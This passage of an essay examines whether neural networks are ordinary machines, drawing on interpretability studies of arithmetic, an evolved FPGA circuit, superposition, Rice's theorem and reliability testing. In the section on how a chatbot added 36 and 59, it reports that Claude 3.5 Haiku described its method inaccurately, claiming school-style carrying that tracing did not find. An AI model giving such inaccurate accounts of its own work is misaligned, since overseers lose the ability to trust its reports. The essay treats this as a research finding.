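In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a very small transformer did clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the numbers start again after 12. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the network as adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2.

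A network has no dial, but it can store each position as two numbers, the height of the tip of the hand (the cosine of the angle) and how far it is to the right (the sine). It can then get the position of the sum by multiplying and adding:

height of sum = height of a × height of b − side of a × side of b

side of sum = side of a × height of b + height of a × side of b

The 9 has a height of 0 and a side of −1, and the 5 has a height of −0.87 and a side of 0.5. For these values, the formulas give a height of 0.5 and a side of 0.87, which is the position of 2 o'clock. The network learned to use trigonometry without being told to.

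Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same method in three language models with six to eight billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77% and 98% right. The models represent each number by its position on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 sits at 6. Adding 59 moves it 9 places around the circle to 5, the last digit of 95.

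To check whether the models use this shape, the researchers replaced the internal numbers for one of the two addends with values computed from the fitted helix. They also tried values from a general-purpose summary of the same size that doesn't assume circles. The table shows each method's effect in GPT-J, at the layer where it worked best, as a share of the effect of inserting the real internal numbers.

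| Task | Helix | General-purpose summary |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |

The helix performs better than the alternatives for addition and subtraction but worse for division and multiplication, so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix leaves out. As a control, the researchers fitted a helix to the numbers in a shuffled order, and this helix had no causal effect.

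The researchers traced the sum through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together at the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with simple waves of the expected periods, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

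But they could not isolate the step in the middle. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric formulas above, but they did not find the multiplications, and they write that Nanda's team had not found them either. Their account therefore covers what goes into the crucial step and what comes out, but not how the step works.

### How a chatbot added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They could not read off what its neurons do, because a single neuron often has several unrelated jobs. Instead, they trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million units called features. Each feature is inactive most of the time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas. For a given prompt, they graphed which features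 affected which. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model produced "Sacramento".

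Researchers traced how a language model adds 36 and 59, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses a kind of memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

The model also used the same table entry in text that did not look like arithmetic. In academic references to the journal *Polymer*, it has to predict the year of volume 36. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

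The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. When they traced this longer conversation, they found the same two paths and no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the adjustment of its weights, and nothing kept the two in agreement. So a chatbot's account of its own method is poor evidence of what happens inside it, whether it describes a familiar procedure or claims that something mysterious is going on.

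The methods in GPT-J and Haiku may be more alike than they sound. A circle that repeats every ten numbers gives the last digit, as the memorised table does, and the straight line gives the size. But the teams studied different models with different tools, and their results do not show whether the two models use the same method.

### Networks made to be easier to read

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a language model that would be easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes how they forced most of the weights to zero during training, which left each neuron with few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed parts of the model until they had the smallest group, or circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about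 equally well. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

In Simon's terms, the sparse networks are closer to being nearly decomposable. Both kinds do the same sort of arithmetic on the same sort of chip, and how easily a person can explain them depends on how training arranged the connections.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) defines two checks that an explanation of a single weight has to pass and applies them to sparse and ordinary models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the ordinary ones. This strengthens the case that training can produce networks with readable parts. It also confirms how unreadable individual weights are in ordinary models, which make up most of the models in use.

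People can also build a network whose workings they already know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Given a few lines that count how often each word has occurred so far, Tracr would produce a network that does the same. Because the workings of these networks are known, researchers can test their methods on them, as Jonas and Kording did on the 6502.

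Compiled networks show that a transformer can have a complete, readable explanation, but they show much less about trained transformers. The compiler's developers say that it falls short of real models in efficiency, realism and the range of programs it can express, and that probably nobody will ever compile a full language model with it. A method that explains a compiled network may still fail on a trained one.

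### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the published examples from the successes and then simplified the graphs by hand, grouping features that seemed to belong together.

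Their substitute also differs from the real model, and they fill the gap with error terms, corrections that nobody can interpret. They copy the real attention weights without explaining them, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last word but not why the attention heads moved it. In some experiments they had to push features far beyond their normal range to change the answer, which suggests that they had found only part of the cause. They warn that the method would quite likely miss a computation that mattered for safety. In the company's blog post about the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, they say they "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

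The other studies leave similarly important gaps. The reconstructed formula doesn't account for a third of the variation in the ranker's scores, even though ranking by relevance is a narrow task and the network is tiny compared with a chatbot. For addition in GPT-J, the helix recovers most, but not all, of the effect of the actual numbers, and the model itself gets about a fifth of the sums wrong. These results don't show that researchers can explain large language models in general.

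### Several explanations for one network

Another difficulty is that more than one explanation of a system can pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that could each reproduce a network's behaviour alone, and several interpretations of a single circuit. They also found different algorithms that matched the same network under intervention, and different places in the network where one algorithm could be said to run.

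This can happen when a network has backup parts. Suppose a network contains two groups of neurons that each compute exclusive-or, and its output is 1 if either group gives 1. One researcher deletes the first group, sees no change and reports that the second group is the circuit. Another deletes only the second group, also sees no change and reports that the first group is the circuit. Each has found a working circuit but is wrong to call it *the* circuit, like the geneticist who disabled only one of two groups of genes. Parallel paths are common in practice, and Lindsey and colleagues found them for almost every prompt they investigated.

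*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) identifies a problem with causal abstraction, a popular standard for proving that a network follows a proposed algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm for adding three numbers is to add the first two and then add the third. The intermediate total is 3 for 1, 2 and 5, and 7 for 4, 3 and 5. A researcher takes the internal numbers that supposedly represent the 7 and puts them into the network's run on 1, 2 and 5. If the network is following the algorithm, it should now answer 12.

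To do this, the researcher needs a rule that says which internal numbers stand for the intermediate total. Researchers usually assume a simple, linear rule. Sutter and colleagues show that the test is uninformative if there is no limit on how complicated the rule can be. In untrained networks with random weights, they used complicated rules to get more than 80% of such swaps to come out as an algorithm predicted. Those networks had learned no algorithm, so the success must have come from the rule.

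This affects some results more than others. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number with a line and four circles, and their shuffled control failed, as it should have. The formula that Lu and colleagues fitted to the ranker is a weighted sum, and random ingredients predicted nothing. Neither result looks like an artefact of an overly flexible rule, but both are open to rival accounts of the kind that Méloux and colleagues found. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves mention one by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm. Another team found that even some tiny transformers trained on clock arithmetic used what the team called the Pizza algorithm, which differs from Nanda's method.

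The network's causes are still definite. Méloux and colleagues could list every weight in their networks and compute the effect of any change to them. The rival explanations summarize the same set of causes differently, and they can imply different results for experiments that nobody has yet run. The results undermine a researcher's claim to have found the one correct summary.

### From selected cases to the rest

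Ranking and addition were promising subjects because people already had methods for them that a network might have rediscovered. Nobody has a formula for Gyges's poem about bees, so success with addition may be weak evidence about poetry. But Lindsey and colleagues did find some evidence from poetry. They had Haiku write a line to rhyme with "grab it", and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line began. The line ended in "rabbit", and when they suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and knowing the planned rhyme does not explain the rest of the line.

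The successes only weakly support the claim that every behaviour of a large network has a short explanation. The success rate of a quarter is not a fair estimate for other prompts, because the researchers did not draw the prompts at random or judge success by a fixed standard. Explaining the remaining three-quarters may require better tools, or those cases may have no short explanation, as Gyges suspects of a perfectly optimised system.

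The claim that large networks contain no mechanism holds up much worse, because if it were true, the interventions should have failed. Instead, researchers changed a table entry and moved a date by three years. The unexplained remainder gives little reason to think that these networks differ from ordinary machines, since it comes from the same file of weights as the parts that researchers have explained. Researchers can intervene on the MLPs that Lu and colleagues left out of their study just as they can on the attention heads it traced, and the missing third of the variation is a gap in their formula, like the missing step in Zamecnik's diagram of the cell.

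## When a system that is hard to explain does have a different causal structure

People sometimes fail to explain a system because its parts affect one another in an unusual way. Defenders of the argument from opacity can point to such cases. The best example is a circuit on a standard chip that did its job almost perfectly, but not in the way its wiring diagram implied. Someone who dismissed questions about it by saying "it's only a logic chip" would have been wrong about how it worked.

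### A circuit that used more than its wires

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes how a program at the University of Sussex produced this circuit. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small cells that an engineer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Each cell can carry out a simple logical operation, such as AND, and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The chip has 4,096 cells, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner, whose settings take up 1,800 bits.

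The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible with a hundred such cells.

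Thompson's program searched for the settings using a method modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits and loaded each onto the real chip. It played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining and slightly altering strings, mostly ones with high scores. At five seconds per circuit, the run took two to three weeks.

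None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. After 2,550, the best one gave outputs that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, it worked except for rare spikes, which disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. On the diagram, he crossed out everything that had no path of wires to the output, which left about half of the circuit. Separately, he had a program hold cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and release a cell whenever the circuit got worse. The program could not hold 32 of the cells constant without doing harm, including some he had crossed out. Holding one of these crossed-out cells constant made the circuit perform much worse, even though no neighbour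 used that cell's own output. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

These cells were causes of the output by Woodward's definition, because intervening on them changed it. An engineer who knew every setting but took the wiring diagram as a full list of causes would have been wrong about the causal structure and predicted no change.

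The digital description failed because it is only approximately true of any chip. A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output usually ends up fully on or fully off. Engineers follow rules, such as making gates wait for a clock, so that the voltages in between don't matter. Thompson's search followed no such rules and kept whatever raised the score. As a result, the circuit also depended on conditions that a digital designer can normally ignore:

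| Change | Effect on the final circuit |
|---|---|
| A light bulb warms the chip to 43 °C | The output for the faster tone is no longer steady |
| Open windows cool it to 23.5 °C | The output for the slower tone is no longer steady |
| The same settings go into another part of the same chip | The score falls by about 7% |
| The same settings go into another chip of the same model | The circuit performs worse |

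The temperature stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C during the search, and over that range the circuit worked perfectly. It also adapted easily to the new part of the chip, where a different member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score and another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

Later analysis explained part of the mechanism. The circuit responds to the length of each high pulse in the tone. Every signal researchers could measure settled within about 20 billionths of a second of the start of a pulse and stayed constant until the pulse ended. Yet 200 billionths of a second after the end, the output already depended on how long the pulse had been. Neither a simulation of the digital circuit nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. A small stray charge may build up or drain away during the pulse, but nobody has confirmed this. The role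 of the unconnected cells was easier to explain. They all lay on or beside the routes of signals whose timing mattered, and changing the delays on those routes in the simulation had a similar effect.

The defender of the argument from opacity is right that this circuit was hard to explain partly because its causal structure differed from that of the digital circuits engineers know. But every proposed mechanism, from stray charge to the power supply, is ordinary physics. Engineers usually keep such effects too small to matter.

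Thompson's result doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. His search tested settings on one physical chip, so it could exploit that chip's peculiarities. Training a network adjusts numbers whose effects follow from defined arithmetic, and companies routinely copy the finished weights to thousands of processors. The answers may differ slightly because of rounding, as Thinking Machines Lab found, but a network that relied on stray charge in one processor would stop working when copied to another. If a neural network has an unusual causal structure, it has to be in the pattern of its weights.

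### Sixteen sentences in four hidden neurons

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some networks have an unusual causal structure, because no separate part of them stores any one fact. Connectionism models the mind with neural networks. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires.

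Everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate items. A man can forget that he left his car keys in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. A belief can also affect what someone thinks or does on one occasion and not on another. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Most people would think there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

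Ramsey and colleagues built a small network as an example of a system without such items. It had 16 inputs, one output and a hidden layer of four neurons between them. They wrote each of 16 sentences as a string of ones and zeros, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for the ten true sentences and below 0.1 for the six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training data.

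They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". A database would have stored the extra fact as a separate entry, but the second network's weights differed from the first's in many places, and no part corresponded to the new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues argue that every answer uses many weights and every weight helps determine many answers, so it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. They conclude that if human memory works like this, which they did not claim, nothing in the head matches what people call a belief.

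Facts can share their storage in much simpler systems. Suppose we fit a straight line to the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) by least squares, a standard method for finding the closest fit. The line has a slope of 1 and a height of 0 where x is 0. If we add the point (3, 5) and fit again, the slope becomes 1.6 and the height −0.4. Both numbers have changed, and neither stores the fourth point. Surveyors and astronomers were fitting lines like this by hand two centuries ago, so shared storage is not evidence of an exotic kind of machine.

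Comparing the two networks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks trained on the same 16 sentences from different random starting weights would probably differ in many places too. A better test would be to alter one network's weights repeatedly and count how many answers change each time. If the network is fully connected, it has only 73 adjustable numbers, so the test would be quick.

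### Replies to the argument about beliefs

Critics suggested that the networks might store facts in separate places that nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter a sentence across many memory locations, so that nobody could find it by glancing at the memory. Someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a hidden code of this kind in their networks, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critics. Their argument therefore depends partly on nobody having found such a code, which may only be because nobody has looked hard enough.

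Other critics suggested that the code is the pattern of values in the network's hidden neurons. When the network processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden neurons take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence has its own set of four. Ramsey and colleagues answer that this pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they are thinking about something else. The critics then suggested that the belief is the network's lasting tendency to produce the pattern. But the same weights produce all these tendencies, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

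The philosopher Andy Clark thought that a belief could cause an action without having a separate part of the brain to itself. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, describes Clark's proposal with the example of a man who sees a car crash and dials 999. The man wouldn't have dialled if he hadn't believed there was a crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. On this view, the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats did not, however his brain stores them.

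Stich replies that this test fails for Clouseau. Suppose that only the belief about the train led him to his conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly indicate that the belief about the train didn't matter. The geneticist with a backup group of genes had the same problem and solved it by switching off the backup first. To do the same with Clouseau, an experimenter would have to remove the belief about the hotel and leave the one about the train intact. Whether that is possible depends on how separately his brain stores the two beliefs, so Andy Clark's proposal does not entirely avoid the question of causal structure.

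Another reply accepts that the network has no separate parts but denies that this would mean there are no beliefs. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan points out that quantum physics does not support our everyday picture of medium-sized objects either, and nobody concludes that there are no tables. Stich himself later wrote that even if everyday psychology says many false things about beliefs, it takes a further argument to show that beliefs don't exist, and that he had come to doubt anyone could supply one.

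These later replies don't affect the claim about the network, which may well store its facts without a separate part for each, whatever that implies about human beings. The possibility of a hidden code is more relevant here because researchers have since found something like one in larger networks.

### More features than neurons

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is something the network can detect in its input, such as the presence of French words. With one feature per neuron, two neurons could represent only two features, but they can represent three if each feature has its own combination of values across both neurons.

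Suppose a network has to note whether a text mentions dogs, contains French and contains computer code. It has two neurons that can hold negative as well as positive numbers, and training has given each feature a pair of values:

- dogs: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, these pairs are three arrows of equal length that point as far apart as possible. When a text has more than one of the features, the network adds their pairs. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. For a text that only mentions dogs, the total for dogs is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The total for French is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0.

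| Text | Values of the two neurons | Reading for dogs | Reading for French | Reading for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code only | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network makes no mistakes when the features occur one at a time. When two occur together, its readings are weaker, and when all three do, it detects none of them. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features seldom occur together, which is plausible for the many specialised topics in a large collection of text. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks and found that they learned arrangements like this when most features were absent from most inputs.

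A researcher who studied these neurons one at a time might conclude that the network has no separate parts, because each neuron affects more than one reading. Holding the first neuron at 0 eliminates the reading for dogs, but it also lowers the readings for French and code from 1 to 0.75. Holding the second at 0 makes French and code impossible to tell apart.

A researcher who knew the three pairs could remove French from the text with dogs and French by subtracting (−0.5, 0.87) from the neurons' values, which leaves (1, 0), the correct values for dogs alone. So the network does have parts that someone can change one at a time, but each one is a combination of neurons. The separation is incomplete, because removing French also raises the reading for dogs from 0.5 to 1. In Simon's terms, the features come closer than the neurons to being nearly decomposable.

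Superposition is probably one reason Lindsey and colleagues found neurons with several unrelated functions. It would also account for some of the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out. A neuron's value lasts only a moment, but the weights that write and read each combination of values persist between uses. This does not mean that every fact in a large network has its own combination, and nobody has shown that the facts in the 16-sentence network do.

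This arrangement is part of the network's structure, and it makes the network harder to explain than an ordinary program, in which a variable called "language" usually holds only the language. But programmers have long packed several values into one stored number to save space, and anyone can check the arithmetic in the table by hand.

### Is AI software?

Some people accept this arithmetic and still think learned systems belong to a new category. David Manheim (2024), in *AI Is Not Software*, compares them to wedding photographs and video meetings, which depend on software although nobody would call them software. People do not look for a faulty line of code when a meeting goes badly.

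Manheim's case is mostly about how people make, test and repair these systems. Programmers write code for a purpose, test each part on cases they chose in advance, and edit the code when a test fails. Nobody writes a language model's weights. Its developers give it exams meant for people and find out afterwards what it can do. If it does something wrong, they usually train it further or reword its instructions.

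One commenter on *AI Is Not Software* objected that the computer is "quite literally executing code to produce the output". The commenter added that software can include random draws and that programs often fail because of interactions no programmer foresaw. Others said that Manheim was really describing the difference between code and data, with the weights as data. But a programmer could compile the weights into the program as constants. The weights would then be part of the code and the outputs would be the same, so we can't learn how the system works from whether its weights are called code or data.

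A commenter called gjm improved on Manheim's wording by saying that an AI system is software in roughly the sense that a human being is chemistry. A doctor can sometimes treat low mood with a drug that acts on brain chemistry, and an engineer can sometimes fix a network's training by changing the code, though the usual explanations of why these fixes work are often too simple or wrong. But thinking about chemistry usually won't help anyone understand why a person did something, just as thinking about code usually won't help them understand why an AI system did something.

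Manheim took up this comparison in a second post, *Technologies and Terminology*, written with a good deal of help from the AI researcher Abram Demski. Manheim concedes there that the first post was wrong in the sense that it would be wrong to deny that the body is chemistry. The revised argument is that as technology went from tools to machines, then to electric, electronic and digital devices, some of these steps required new concepts because the old ones had stopped being useful. A circuit designer thinks about currents and components, while a programmer thinks about variables and algorithms. Software is only a state of the hardware, but someone who thought only in those terms would not have foreseen the profession of programming. Manheim and Demski think deep learning is a step of the same size, and they suggest the name "deepware".

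An engineer who read the posts replied that nobody understands large conventional systems either. A small bug can take weeks to find, and a team may never learn the cause of a rare one. So engineers test the system from outside and measure how often it fails, and they can do the same with AI. In the comments on *AI Is Not Software*, an engineer also describes how developers wrap a learned model in ordinary code that takes control away from it when the risk is high. Manheim answers that factories and building projects need such engineering too, and nobody concludes that they are software. He also maintains that people can understand at least large sections of any big software project, but that no one understands the huge lists of numbers in a language model.

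The contrast is less sharp than Manheim suggests. Weizenbaum would have questioned how well anyone understands the big projects, and interpretability researchers have now explained some pieces of the networks. There is still a practical difference, because an engineer who finds the faulty line in a payroll program can usually correct it without disturbing the rest, but can seldom do the same with a weight in a network.

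Manheim and Demski make a reasonable case for new concepts. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot invents references will learn more from studying its training data and internal features than from reading the code that multiplies its matrices. But needing new concepts to explain a system does not imply that new causes are at work in it. Biologists speak of hunger and fear in animals, and those words are useful because of how an animal's chemistry is organised. A useful concept can point to real structure, but researchers have to find that structure before they can say how it differs from that of other programs.

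### Sorting the differences

All of these cases involve only physical causes. That includes Thompson's circuit, which looks most like an exception because part of its mechanism is still unknown. It responds to heat and to the choice of chip, as a physical device would.

Several of the differences are real differences in how cleanly a system divides into parts. Cells in Thompson's circuit affected one another across boundaries that the chip's designers had meant to be firm. In a network with superposition, features share neurons. Both systems are still partly separable, since most of the circuit's 100 cells could be held constant without any effect, and the three features interfere only when they occur together.

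Other differences are in how the system came about. Nobody chose the circuit's settings or a network's weights for a purpose. This makes unusual structure more likely, because designers limit how parts interact so that they can follow their own work. But learned systems don't always have unusual structure. For example, the two ranking weights that RankNet learned served the same functions as the weights an engineer had typed in.

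The proposal to call AI "deepware" is about which concepts are useful to people, which depends partly on what they want to do. A technician who has to keep a data centre cool can think of a language model as a source of heat. That doesn't help someone who has to stop the model inventing references, and neither does thinking of it as a list of instructions.

| Difference | What it concerns | How people can establish it |
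|---|---|---|
| Cells matter although no wire joins them to the output | Decomposability | Hold each cell constant and measure the output |
| One weight helps to store many facts | Decomposability | Change the weight and count the answers that change |
| Features share neurons | Decomposability | Find each feature's combination, change it and check the other features |
| No person chose the settings or weights | Origin | Find out how people made the system |
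| Programming concepts give little help | Concepts useful to people | Compare predictions made with different concepts |

None of the methods in the last column relies on a system being hard to explain. Suppose an engineer receives two chips that distinguish the two tones, one with Thompson's circuit and one with a conventional circuit whose documentation has been lost. At first, both may be equally hard to explain. The engineer can learn that they have different causal structures by warming them with a light bulb, copying their settings to other chips, or holding their cells constant one by one. Their opacity is a good reason to run these tests, but it doesn't distinguish the chips, because they share it.

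## What follows, and what does not, from a system being a machine

Knowing that a neural network is a machine rules out only non-physical causes. To conclude that it is predictable, controllable, harmless or mindless, we need a further premise about the particular machine. People sometimes mistakenly draw these conclusions without one, which may seem natural because familiar machines such as toasters have all four properties.

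### Predicting what a program will do

Determinism makes a machine predictable in a limited sense: anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can find out what it will do with an input by running the copy. People without a copy, such as those Turing challenged to predict his program's replies, can't use this method. It also covers only one input at a time, while the owner of a payroll program wants to know whether any input could make it pay someone a negative amount.

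Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general method can answer questions like that correctly for every program. His theorem applies to every non-trivial property of what a program does, such as returning the square of any number it receives. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, such as being a hundred lines long.

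The proof relies on Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. If there were such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it computes squares. If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any program A finishes on a given input. We would write a new program that receives a number n, runs A on the given input, ignores the result and then returns n × n. This new program computes squares if A finishes, and never returns anything if A runs forever. Checking it would therefore reveal whether A finishes, but Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program and input. A similar argument works for any other non-trivial property of what programs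 do.

Despite Rice's theorem, people can prove things about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program consisting only of "return n × n" computes squares. Programmers can also write in restricted languages that make proofs easier, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

The theorem is even less of an obstacle for one pass through a neural network, which finishes after a fixed number of steps and accepts a finite number of possible inputs. Somebody could in principle try them all, though a chatbot has far too many possible prompts for this to be practical.

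Researchers disagree about what Rice's theorem means for AI. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, which they define as its outputs meeting a chosen standard. They add that developers could still build provably aligned models from operations that are themselves proven. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a similar argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, saying that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether we can decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Whoever is right, a company can't learn from a result about arbitrary machines whether it could prove such a property of the particular model it is about to release.

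### Relying on a system that nobody can explain

People can control a machine without being able to explain it, if they can find out how often it goes wrong and step in when it does. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend relying on computer simulations in this way, a view they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result, even without following the steps, if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good too if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one.

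Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can also see whether different models agree, look at how well the same techniques have worked before, and ask experts. In one comparison of different models, Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy in two ways, one following individuals and the other following populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5% to 10% more of the population affected.

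Durán and Formanek accept that researchers need reasons to trust each of these checks, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and warns that high accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored about 0.95 on a measure of how well it separated the groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, so it had apparently found some real difference between the photographs. Durán argues that this still gives no reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of their face. A network can tell two collections of photographs apart by differences that have nothing to do with crime.

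### What a clean record shows

If a system has never failed in testing, statisticians can work out how high its failure rate could still plausibly be. Suppose it gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is

(1 − p)^3000

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance is lower. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is a rounding of the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996.

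Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing none does not show that a treatment never causes them, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. The same applies to chatbots, since a tester who only searches the answers for obscene words will miss dangerous medical advice. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 test conversations were in Welsh, the limit for Welsh is 3/150, or 2%.

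A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could fail in nearly 1,000 of them and still be within the 0.1% limit. The trials also have to be independent, so a tester learns little more from 3,000 rewordings of one question than from asking it once.

Most importantly, the limit holds only for inputs like those tested. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives examples from medicine. A diagnostic program can do worse, although nobody has changed it, after a hospital replaces its records software or after news of a celebrity's rare illness sends many more people to the doctor with the same worry. If its developers retrain it to fix this, it may give a different diagnosis for the same symptoms. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 trials were of the old version and don't count towards a limit for the new one.

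Hatherley also doubts that computational reliabilism helps a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program. On that view, the doctor should follow whichever of the two is more reliable, but the program might do better across the whole population while the doctor does better with a particular group of patients.

Developers usually see some failures in testing and can fix or plan for them, but they worry more about the kinds they have not yet seen. The chance that the next trial brings a new kind of failure can be estimated with the Good–Turing method, published by I. J. Good in 1953, which is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If a coding agent fails in ten different ways over 3,000 tasks, and six of those ways occur only once, that chance is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%.

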